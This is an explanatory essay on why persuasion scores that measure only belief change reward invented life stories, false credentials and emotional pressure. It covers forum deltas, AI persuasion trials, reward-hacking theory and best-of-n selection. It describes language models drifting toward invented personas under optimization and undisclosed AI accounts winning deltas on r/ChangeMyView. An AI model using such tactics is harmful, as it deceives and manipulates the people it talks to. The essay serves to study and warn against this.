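# Why outcome-only persuasion scores reward invented identities and emotional manipulation

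## What a persuasion score counts and what it leaves out

An outcome-only persuasion score measures how much a listener's stated belief changed, but not how the change came about. Researchers use such scores to compare arguments, campaigns use them to choose between messages, and AI researchers use them to test and sometimes train language models (the systems behind chatbots). The persuader and the listener can each be a person or a model. The worry is that anyone who tries to maximize such a score will drift toward invented life stories, false expertise and emotional pressure, because these take little effort and often work.

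On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Suppose someone posts that their city should not lower its speed limit. One reply links to a study of collisions before and after a similar change elsewhere and explains why the result should carry over. The writer of another reply invents a little brother and says a speeding driver killed him outside his school. The poster gives both replies a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that changed someone's view. Each reply therefore scores one, although the second took only five minutes to write. Anyone who studied the scores to learn how to argue would conclude that the two methods are equally good.

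### How people score persuasion

On r/ChangeMyView, the people being persuaded score the arguments. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) reports that posters must explain their view in at least 500 characters and stay to talk with the people who contest it. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster responds with the Δ character (a "delta") and explains why and how the view changed. A program, DeltaBot, confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. The Next Web (2019) quoted a rule that any user should give a delta to a comment that changed their view, but Tan and colleagues counted only deltas from original posters.

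A delta records that a poster's view changed, but not by how much. In *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, Na and DeDeo (2022) describe a poster who argued that the law should treat massive companies and local businesses differently. The post drew over a hundred responses in six hours, and the poster gave deltas to three. One reply suggested that clear definitions of "large" and "small" would be hard to write, another that the law already treated the two differently, and another that the proposed fix would probably hurt the people the poster wanted to help. A poster could award a delta for the point about definitions and still keep most of the original view.

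Deltas are rare on this forum, but the exact rate depends on which comments are counted. Na and DeDeo found one on roughly 1% of 5.8 million replies and counter-replies. That total includes all the back-and-forth beneath each post, so the figure is not a success rate per attempt. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers posts on social and political topics, where original posters gave deltas to 38,165 of about 3.7 million comments, again close to 1%. They answered another 504,550 comments without giving a delta, so the rate was about 7% among the comments they responded to. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives a higher typical rate of 10–15% of counterarguments.

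Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Replying early helped even people who were new to the forum. A delta count therefore reflects timing as well as the quality of the argument.

Survey experiments use a number on a scale instead of an award. In the trials that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, they rated their agreement with statements on that issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared group averages:

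belief shift = mean final rating of the listeners who had the persuasive conversation − mean final rating of a control group who did not

The control group accounts for changes that would have happened without any persuasion, since people often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the belief shift is 8 points. The models achieved about that much (8.34 points) when told only to be as persuasive as they could. An average shift of 8 points could mean that every listener moved by 8, or that one in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

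Other researchers replace the human listener with a language model. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a courtroom game based on criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and another plays a juror. The juror starts with a fixed probability of convicting, 0.5 if neutral and 0.1 if stubborn, and reports a new probability after each of three turns. The prosecutor's persuasive effect is μ₃ − μ₀, the final probability minus the starting one. Moving a juror to 0.9 therefore scores 0.8 if the juror started out stubborn and 0.4 if neutral. Simulated jurors are inexpensive and can be run repeatedly without fatigue, so they suit training, where a model needs feedback on a very large number of attempts. However, the score measures how easily one model is persuaded,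 which may differ from how easily a person is.

For its *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on its o1 model, OpenAI ran a test built on r/ChangeMyView that used ratings instead of deltas. It collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. Based on 3,000 of these grades, a randomly chosen reply from o1 or any of three other models beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80–90% of the time. The evaluators had not written the original posts, so the test measured how persuasive a reply seemed to a bystander, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The published description does not mention any check on whether the facts or experiences in the replies were real.

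OpenAI has since changed how it handles persuasion. In 2024 the company graded persuasion as one of the risks under its Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking dangerous capabilities, and rated o1 "medium" for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of that process and left it to rules on model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company appeared to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk category. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists "harmful manipulation" among the severe risks, but it describes the company's approach to that risk as exploratory and favors monitoring after release over testing before it. None of the seven headline safety points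 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) concerns persuasion.

### What the number omits

Deltas and belief shifts, from real or simulated listeners, don't show whether the persuader's claims are true. Checking the claims is a separate, large task. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from their conversations. Wei and colleagues chose the courtroom partly to make checking manageable. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence, and a factual claim with no basis in the list counts as a fabrication. They point out that grounded claims are much harder to tell from invented ones in an open-ended debate, where a persuader may bring in any fact.

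It is even harder to verify that speakers are who they say they are. A listener can check a claim about collision rates against public records, but can't look up a pseudonymous account's claim about a dead brother, and asking for proof would be cruel if the story were true. This difficulty also allowed researchers to run undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView in 2024 and 2025 and collect deltas with them.

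Most persuasion scores are measured within minutes of the exchange, so they leave out whether the shift lasts. In two studies that followed up with participants, much of it had gone. Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people after a month and found that 36–42% of the original shift from conversations with the model GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

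Some of the measured change that fades may never have been a change in belief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbot conversations with 1,035 participants, took ratings only at the end of the session and acknowledges that such ratings cannot separate a lasting change of mind from "transient compliance". A listener who gives in to end a guilt trip can give the same rating as one who agrees after thinking hard. The paper suggests that future studies look at behavior, such as what people will pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes such a test, which counted the money that listeners donated after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Donations are harder to fake than ratings, but a behavioral score still doesn't record the method of persuasion, so money won with an invented hardship counts as much as money won honestly.

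The scores also leave out whether listeners would accept the method if they knew about it. Deltas come closest, because the poster has to explain why their view changed, but they can only explain what they know. Someone persuaded by the story of the dead brother will sincerely credit the story, without knowing that it was invented.

The usual distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation depends largely on whether the listener would accept the method. Persuasion covers any influence on a belief that the listener could in principle resist. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call it rational when it works by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulation when it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the listener's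 ability to decide. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe the same distinction from the listener's side. People who have changed their minds for reasons understand how it happened and stand by the change, while people who discover a manipulation feel "played". An appeal to emotion can be either rational or manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that relevant feelings belong in good reasoning, so when a woman who really lost a brother to a speeding driver tells her story, her grief is part of the evidence. Emotional manipulation replaces reasons with pressure through guilt, fear, shame, urgency or feigned sympathy. The distinction doesn't depend on results, since an honest argument can still do harm. Some cases are hard to classify, such as El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits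 but also shames clients about their bodies, or Jones and Bergen's example of a persuader who picks true facts from one side only. Researchers often settle for a score calculated by subtraction partly because judges can disagree about such cases but not about the arithmetic.

### A sound measurement and a bad target

Despite these gaps, a randomized comparison with a control group is a good way to measure how much a conversation persuades people on average. A researcher testing whether guilt trips work needs a score that ignores method, because a score that penalized guilt trips would understate how well they work.

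Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once it becomes the target of optimization, which happens to a persuasion score when somebody uses it to decide what to keep. As long as most people on r/ChangeMyView argue honestly, a delta is fair evidence of a good argument, since a good argument is the usual way to get one. A user who sets out to climb the leaderboard has no reason to rely only on good arguments. The same is true of any optimizer, meaning any process that keeps what raises a score, such as a person learning from results, a campaign running tests or a model in training. Formal versions of the law distinguish several ways a measure can diverge from its purpose, but the simple version explains much of the problem with persuasion scores, because if honesty adds nothing to the score, an optimizer will give it up wherever something else adds more.

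Hackenburg and colleagues used belief shift both to measure how persuasive each model was and to train a reward model, which predicted how much a reply would shift a listener's belief. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest prediction, a method called best-of-n selection. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers could see the drop in accuracy because they had checked the models' claims separately, whereas the belief ratings alone would have shown only an improvement.

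## The argument step by step

The drop in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found fits a general argument about what happens when an optimizer works to raise a persuasion score. The argument has five premises:

1. The score depends only on how far the listener's belief moves.
2. Some deceptive tactics, such as invented identities and guilt trips, move beliefs.
3. Those tactics cost less than honest ones that would move beliefs as far.
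4. The optimizer can reach them, because it sometimes tries them or sees others succeed with them.
5. Nothing other than the score holds the optimizer back.

If all five premises are true, the optimizer will shift effort from honest tactics to deceptive ones for as long as the shift raises the score. None of the premises requires an intention to deceive. The conclusion covers only the direction of the shift, because its size depends on numbers that aren't in the premises.

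### What fails without each premise

An outcome-only score satisfies premise 1 by definition. If a designer instead subtracts points for fabrications, a lie raises the average score only when its gain exceeds the expected penalty, which may be small. For example, if a fact-checker penalizes one fabrication in five by 10 points, the expected penalty is 2 points, so a lie that gains 3 points still raises the score on average.

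Without premise 2, an optimizer would drop deceit like any other tactic that doesn't work. There is reason to expect the premise to hold somewhere, because a persuader who may say anything can use both honest and dishonest messages. Their best possible score is therefore at least as high as that of someone who sticks to the truth, and it is higher only if some dishonest message beats the best honest one. Experiments have to determine whether one does, and the answer varies with the listener and the setting.

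Premise 3, that deceit is easier than honesty, is clearest for human persuaders, who can invent a brother in far less time than it takes to find and read a study. The difference is less obvious for a language model, since a false sentence takes as much computing to write as a true one of the same length. Honesty mainly restricts what a model can say, because the true evidence on a question is limited and may not suit the listener, whereas an invented detail can be whatever would work best. If deceit were only as easy as honesty, an optimizer might still use some of it, so this premise affects how much deceit to expect more than whether to expect any.

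Premise 4 fails for a forum user who never thinks of lying, or a model that never writes as an invented person, because an optimizer can't keep a tactic it has never encountered. This protection is weak, though, since a single visible success may be enough to make the tactic available.

Premise 5 is false for most people most of the time. Few users of r/ChangeMyView would invent a dead brother even if they were sure it would earn them a delta. Someone who sells to the same customers every year has a reputation to protect, and a company may fear a lawsuit. These restraints work only if they outweigh the gain from deception and survive the optimization. Collecting deltas may leave a user's conscience unchanged, but training a model on a persuasion score changes the same network that holds any honesty it learned in earlier training.

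### A budget model

A small model shows how cost and effectiveness combine. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. A persuader has ten hours to spend. A unit of honest effort, such as finding and explaining a study, takes one hour. A unit of deceptive effort, such as inventing and polishing a life story, takes c hours. With x units of honest effort and y units of deceptive effort, the persuader scores

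score = 4√x + 3√y, where x + cy = 10.

The square roots represent diminishing returns, so a fourth study adds less than the first, as does a fourth sad story. Deceit is less effective than the same amount of honest effort because its coefficient is 3 rather than 4.

To maximize the score, the persuader moves time from one kind of effort to the other until the last minute spent on each adds the same amount. An extra hour of honest work adds 2/√x to the score, and an extra hour of deceit adds 1.5/(c√y). Setting these equal and using up the ten hours gives

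honest share of the budget = 16 / (16 + 9/c).

| | Honest share of time | Score from honest effort | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest effort only | 100% | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Deceit costs four times as much (c = 4) | 88% | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| Equal cost (c = 1) | 64% | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Deceit costs a quarter as much (c = 0.25) | 31% | 7.0 | 22.8 |

When honest work and deceit take the same time per unit, the persuader spends 64% of the time on honest work. When deceit takes a quarter as much time, that share falls to 31%, even though a unit of deceit still persuades less than a unit of honest work. The total score rises from 12.6 with honest argument alone to 22.8, but the part that comes from honest argument falls by almost half, to 7.0.

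In the general version, with coefficients a for honest effort and b for deceit, the honest share is a²/(a² + b²/c). Because the coefficients are squared, halving b, the effectiveness of deceit, has the same effect on the split as quadrupling c. If listeners became suspicious enough to cut b from 3 to 1.5, the honest share at c = 0.25 would return to 64%.

The model's results depend partly on its use of square roots, which make the first few minutes of any tactic extremely productive, so the persuader always uses at least a little deceit. Without diminishing returns, a score of 4x + 3y would lead to all honesty when c is above 0.75 and all deceit when it is below. A real persuader might therefore change very little as c falls, then switch entirely to deceit.

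The other is the fixed budget. Deceit displaces honest work only because both use up the same ten hours. A language model can produce text almost without limit, so its scarce resource is more likely to be the length of a reply or the listener's patience. Where nothing is scarce, the optimizer adds deceit without cutting any of the honest argument, and the listener hears a sound argument and a false story together.

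### Arguing an assigned side

The budget model leaves out whether the persuader's claim is true, which matters a great deal when persuaders don't choose their side. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two opposing claims a persuader must defend, and exactly one of them is true. If sound evidence moves a listener by 10 points but is available only for the true claim, the persuader can use it half the time, and it averages 5 points. An invented story that moves the listener by 6 points on either side averages 6. The story therefore scores higher on average, even though evidence is more persuasive when it is available.

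That comparison assumes the persuader must use a single tactic. A persuader who can tell which side is true will do better by using evidence when arguing the true side and the story when arguing the false one. This strategy averages 8 points, and the persuader is honest half the time. If the effects of evidence and the story are additive, the persuader does better still by telling the story every time and adding evidence when there is some.

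The argument is also weaker when each side has some sound evidence, as on most political questions. If honest evidence scored 10 points on the stronger side and 4 on the weaker, it would average 7, which is more than the story scores.

People who choose what to argue are less exposed to this problem. A user of r/ChangeMyView can reply only to posts that seem wrong. But a prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' courtroom game has to seek a conviction whatever the evidence. A debating team, an advertising agency or a chatbot working for a campaign is in much the same position.

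The psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew a related distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He uses the term "symmetric weapon" for a way of winning disputes that works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. His main example is violence, but he also includes documentaries and rhetoric. Health officials can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a cancer patient saved by tobacco-funded research. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, because in good conditions people who are right can offer stronger evidence. Alexander concludes that a side relying on symmetric weapons can only win "by coincidence", when it happens to have the better speakers or film-makers.

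Alexander was writing about how a society comes to hold true beliefs, and logical debate is good for that because it doesn't help people who are wrong. But a persuader who is assigned a side and scored only on the outcome will be wrong half the time, and logical debate then gives them nothing to say.

The distinction faces several objections, some of them Alexander's own. He says logical debate is slow and difficult, and works only on people who will talk in good faith. His minimum conditions include mutual respect and no audience keeping score. When he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, some Trump supporters replied that it had changed some of their views but not their vote. He argues that minds usually change through many such partial shifts. A rating taken minutes after one conversation could record one small shift, but not the change that a series of them eventually produces,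 so a short test may favor other tactics even where good arguments win in the long run.

A method can also favor the wrong side. Davis Kingsley raised this possibility in a response to the essay, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons*. Alexander took up the same problem in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). He thinks the United States should pay members of Congress far more, since raising their salaries and those of cabinet secretaries to $1 million would cost about $2 per person and might attract better candidates. But he expects he would lose a debate about it on Twitter, where "poor single mothers are starving" takes a few seconds to say and his own argument takes a paragraph. A short format favors whichever position is easier to state. If Alexander is right about salaries, the correct side could lose that debate even when nobody on the other side lies.

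Factual arguments can also be symmetric, and emotional ones can be asymmetric. A valid argument from a false premise can prove anything, so statistics favor the truth only if someone checks them, and an invented statistic works for either side. But personal testimony can be real evidence. Alexander treats even an angry remark about a fascist who killed the speaker's brother as a compressed argument from experience to a general conclusion. If people told stories about losing a brother to a speeding driver only when it had happened to them, the stories would be good evidence that speeding kills. Listeners give such stories weight partly for that reason, and they give an invented story the same weight even though the teller never had the experience that would make it evidence.

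### How an optimizer finds deceit without looking for it

Optimizers work in several different ways, and any of them can lead to a deceptive tactic that nobody planned.

The most familiar way this happens is trial and error. Someone who posts regularly on r/ChangeMyView might notice that replies with a personal angle do well, so they mention a cousin's real car accident. In a later reply the injuries are worse, and later still the accident happened to the writer. This person made a series of small changes and kept the ones that won deltas, without ever deciding to become a liar.

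Imitating honest comments can produce false claims. Suppose a nurse wins a delta with a comment about hospital staffing that begins by saying she is a nurse, which is true and helps readers judge what she knows. A newcomer who isn't a nurse studies winning comments, sees that this opening works, and copies it. The claim is false only in the newcomer's comment, so someone auditing only the original winners would find nothing wrong.

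Best-of-n selection needs no learning. Suppose a language model writes as an invented person in 20% of its drafts, perhaps because people on the internet often describe their own lives when they argue. If the drafts are independent, the chance that a pool of 16 has no invented persona is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so about 97% of pools contain at least one. Even if only 1% of drafts contained an invented persona, about 15% of pools would include one.

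Suppose 20% of drafts contain an invented persona. If the judge has no preference for personas, those drafts will win 20% of the time. Now suppose a persona raises the judge's rating by one standard deviation, a typical gap between one draft's rating and the average, and that ratings otherwise follow a bell curve. With two drafts to choose from, the winner contains a persona about 28% of the time. With 16 drafts, the figure is about 56%. The model's writing and the judge's taste are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from having more drafts to choose from. This can happen without the judge knowing that the persona is invented, since the judge may like the draft simply because it seems sincere.

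In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so 20% of the next drafts would still use personas. If training instead multiplied the odds of a persona by 1.5 in each round, the share would rise from 20% to about 65% after five rounds and 94% after ten. These figures are again illustrative, and real training can stall or go in another direction, but they show how a minority habit can become the normal way of writing. Tactics that were once too rare to matter can spread in the same way.

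### What the formal results prove

Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about the general problem of rewarding an imperfect measure. These theorems are not about persuasion, so they apply here only if their assumptions fit a persuader.

The economic version is older. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, considered workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best bonus. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the formula reduces to

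bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of tested teaching, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of untested teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of untested teaching that each extra unit of tested teaching displaces. If each unit of tested teaching displaces one unit of equally valuable untested teaching, the best bonus is zero. If the ratio is negative, because work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger than B₁.

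Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. They assumed that a job done without any care is worthless, that the contractor can divide attention freely between speed and care, and that contractors will willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat wage. Under these assumptions, any bonus for speed, however small, makes the contractor put all their attention into speed. With a flat wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will follow the homeowner's wishes, so the best contract has no bonus.

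For a persuader, shifting beliefs is the measured task and keeping to the truth is the unmeasured one. Whether rewarding belief shift does harm depends largely on whether the two tasks compete. The reward would encourage fact-checking if checking also made arguments more convincing, but discourage it if checking only took time away from persuasion. The flat-wage result carries over less well because it depends on a worker who will do a decent job without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to avoid training it on belief shift and rely on the habits it already has.

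Neglecting an unmeasured task is also less serious than inventing a dead brother. A closer parallel appears in a footnote by Holmstrom and Milgrom. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students the answers to statewide tests, which raised their scores without teaching them anything.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought this line of work to AI by comparing a reward function, the rule that gives a model its score, to an employment contract that can't cover every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, then asked what happens when the reward leaves out something people value. In their model, the world has several valuable features, but the AI's reward depends on only some of them, and limited resources mean that having more of one eventually requires having less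 of another. They proved that if optimization settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded feature, and get a higher reward, so optimization would not have settled yet.

Their example is a recommendation system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best arrangement puts each at 5, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for ad revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, overall value rises at first and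 then falls below its starting level, whichever two features the designers reward.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, extreme states of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The theorem is less relevant to accuracy, which can't fall below zero true claims, than to something like the harm a listener suffers after acting on a false belief.

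Both theorems assume a fixed reward and an AI that optimizes it for as long as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that loss is no longer guaranteed if people can intervene at regular intervals to change the reward or switch the system off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted feature does nothing for the reward, but truth often helps a persuader, which is why honest effort earns points in the budget model. The theorem therefore applies to the accuracy that listeners don't notice. An optimizer has a reason to keep claims accurate enough to convince, but no reason to check them further.

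Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal, and each has a counterpart in persuasion:

- *Regressional:* the measure equals the goal plus noise, so the highest scores are partly luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. On r/ChangeMyView, the replies with the most deltas include some whose main advantage was arriving early.
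- *Extremal:* a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among ordinary comments, vivid detail may be a sign that the writer was there. The most vivid comment of all may come from someone who was free to make up the details.
- *Causal:* someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. Knowledgeable people often mention their jobs, but mentioning a job doesn't make anyone knowledgeable.
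- *Adversarial:* somebody else's goals enter the picture. The best-known case is the "cobra effect", after a story, possibly untrue, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

The cobra effect fits invented identities best. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a rewarded agent looks for anything that raises the measure, and finds a cause it can increase that the designer had overlooked or treated as constant. The designer of a persuasion score is likely to be thinking about arguments and to treat the speaker's identity as fixed, but an anonymous account can change the identity it claims.

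These categories come with simple equations, but they don't establish that any particular measure will fail or by how much. A critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, finds "adversarial" too broad to be very useful and doubts that Goodhart had the regressional type in mind. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the size of the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Pushing the measure too far is merely useless if huge gaps are sufficiently rare, but it can make things worse if they are more common. In persuasion, a few false stories with enormous effects could therefore matter more than many small exaggerations, because a strong optimizer will look for those stories.

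In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a flawed measure is safe to optimize. They call a measure hackable if it ranks any policy (a rule for choosing what to do) above another that the true goal ranks higher. Otherwise the measure is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on it can't lead to worse results on the true goal.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

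Their main theorem is that such harmless cases disappear once the robot can vary its behavior continuously, for instance by choosing actions with any probability. Then the only unhackable measures are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, apart from the useless case where the measure or the goal treats all policies as equal.

Suppose a persuader has three possible replies. A sound argument scores 4 and does the listener 4 units of good, an invented story scores 3 and does 1 unit of good, and an empty reply scores 0 and does no good. The score ranks the replies in the same order as the listener's good does, so it is unhackable. Now let the persuader also toss a coin between the sound argument and the empty reply, which averages a score of 2 and 2 units of good. The invented story scores higher than the coin toss but does less good, so the score is now hackable, even though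 the three replies and their scores are unchanged.

For any finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is an unhackable measure that differs from the true goal and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem, because the theorem fails if the policies vary along only a single line. With only two replies, for example, any measure that scores them differently ranks them either as the true goal does or in the opposite order. A language model picks its words by probability, and training adjusts those probabilities in very small steps, so the continuous case describes it better than the finite one.

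One pair of replies is enough to show, without a theorem, that an outcome-only persuasion score is hackable. For example, the score ranks a persuasive false account above a less persuasive true one. The theorem matters more for attempts to repair the score. If a designer adds a penalty for one kind of falsehood, the new score is still hackable unless it ranks every possible policy correctly.

A measure that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts every pair of policies that the measure misranks, including pairs that would never come up in training. They also note that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what would worry a designer. It starts from a base policy under which the measure and the true goal are correlated,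 and counts optimization as reward hacking only if the true goal ends up lower than it was under that policy. If the true goal in the budget model is the part of the score that comes from honest argument, and the base policy is a persuader who started out honest, the fall from 12.6 to 7.0 meets the second condition. With a real persuader, that part of the score might fall less, or not at all, depending on how effective the deceptive tactics are and how much of the budget they use. The theorems assume both.

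## Why invented experience and false expertise work

How far an optimizer drifts toward deceit depends on how well deceit works and how easy it is. Invented identities are effective and easy to produce because they imitate honest testimony, which sensible listeners have good reason to believe. Most of what people know about hospital wards, prisons and distant wars comes from others who were there. A nurse who says that two people look after her whole ward at night knows something her listeners don't, and perhaps something no published statistic records. Anyone who ignored all such reports would have less accurate beliefs.

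A first-person report is also hard to rebut. A reader who doubts the nurse can point out that her ward may not be typical, but disputing the report itself means suggesting that she made it up.

Many forums forbid members from accusing each other of lying or bad faith. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) quotes r/ChangeMyView's rules against rudeness and against accusing anyone of being unwilling to change their view. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on moderation software, lists "No bad-faith accusation" among the forum's rules. Physics Forums lets members question a personal story but gives an infraction to anyone who calls the teller a liar, as Ivan Seeking explains in the thread *How Strict Are the Rules for Personal Experience Claims on Physics Forums?* In a Straight Dope message board thread titled *Does accusing someone of lying violate the rules*, somebody asked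 whether members could write "I don't believe you", and a person who had received an official warning for it replied.

Such rules keep arguments civil, but they protect people who invent experiences as well as those who report real ones. Both Physics Forums and the Straight Dope let members report a suspected lie privately, although a moderator usually can't check a stranger's life story either. Other communities restrict personal stories. According to *MoMoE*, r/science removes personal anecdotes from non-professionals and r/AskHistorians bars anecdotal comments, which excludes true stories along with invented ones.

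### Experience, membership and credentials

People make several kinds of claims about themselves, and each persuades differently. Someone who claims lived experience describes an event, such as a brother's death outside his school. This gives the listener evidence that such events can happen, but little evidence of how often they do.

When a speaker claims to belong to a group ("as a Black man", "as a landlord"), listeners fill in the experiences a member would probably have had, so the speaker doesn't need to describe any. The claim also affects how listeners judge motives. When a landlord argues for rent control, listeners can't attribute the argument to self-interest, so they give it more weight than the same words from a tenant. Someone inventing an identity can exploit this by claiming to belong to whichever group listeners would expect to disagree.

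A credential ("I'm an emergency doctor") implies that some institution has tested the speaker. It matters most when listeners can't follow the reasoning and have to decide whom to trust.

Researchers don't always separate claims of experience from claims of expertise. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) codes both "As a doctor..." and a claim of twenty years' work in a field as attempts to build credibility. Coders mark these attempts without needing to know whether the speaker is a doctor. Most of the evidence on what persuades people has the same limit. It shows how listeners respond to a claimed identity, but rarely whether the claim was true.

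### Stories and deltas

Na and DeDeo measured how often different styles of argument win deltas on r/ChangeMyView. They grouped 1,506 words and two-word phrases by how often they appear together, which produced six clusters, then compared comments by their dominant cluster. The average comment had a 1.35% chance of winning a delta.

| Dominant style | Chance of a delta, relative to average |
|---|---|
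| Causation and examples | +23.0% |
| Personal and anecdotal | +19.7% |
| Induction and probability | +15.4% |
| Definitions and clarity | −18.5% |
| Relevance and presumption | −19.4% |
| Deduction and certainty | −20.2% |

Comments in a personal style therefore earned about 16 deltas per thousand, compared with 13 or 14 for comments on average. Na and DeDeo call personal experience the most effective style in their abstract, but causation and examples did slightly better in their detailed results. The advantage of a personal style varied by subject, from 8.9% in discussions of morality and human existence to 26.6% in discussions of religion, music and art.

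These figures measure vocabulary, so they are only a rough guide to the value of an anecdote. The personal cluster includes "never felt" and "personal anecdote", but also "seemed like" and "definitely agree". One of Na and DeDeo's example comments for the cluster is about how fast information now spreads, and describes nothing from the writer's life. Some of the bonus may come from agreeing with the poster before disagreeing.

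The results for individual users show the opposite pattern. Among 22,493 people with at least twenty comments each, those who argued impersonally and concretely, with causes and examples, did 32% better than average. Those who argued personally and abstractly did 28% worse. This may be because skilled debaters prefer causal arguments. It may also be because an honest person has only a few relevant stories, so someone who always argues from experience will often use one that doesn't fit. A person who invents stories doesn't have that limit. An optimizer that copied individual comments that won deltas would learn to sound personal, whereas one that copied the most successful users would learn to explain causes.

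*ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) looked for stories more directly. Seven students judged whether each of 620 posts and comments from the forum contained a story, and rated features such as suspense. The researchers trained models on these judgments and used them to score 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015. They adjusted for comment length and for differences between individual writers and posters. A comment with a story score one standard deviation higher had 57% higher odds of a delta, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%.

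Curiosity, which the students rated by how far a text hints at past events and leaves out details, mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation went with 82% higher odds, compared with 16% for suspense, 6% for an orderly sequence of events and 3% for clear characters. More surprise went with 11% lower odds, but the result reversed when the researchers recorded only whether surprise was present, so it is hard to interpret. The curiosity result is convenient for a fabricator, because leaving out details makes a story both more intriguing and harder to check.

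In one example, an ordinary story was enough to persuade. A poster complained that "be yourself" is useless advice. Someone replied that his parents, several friends and finally a woman he was dating had all told him the same thing before he understood it and stopped pretending on dates. The poster gave him a delta. There is no particular reason to doubt the story, but anyone could have made it up.

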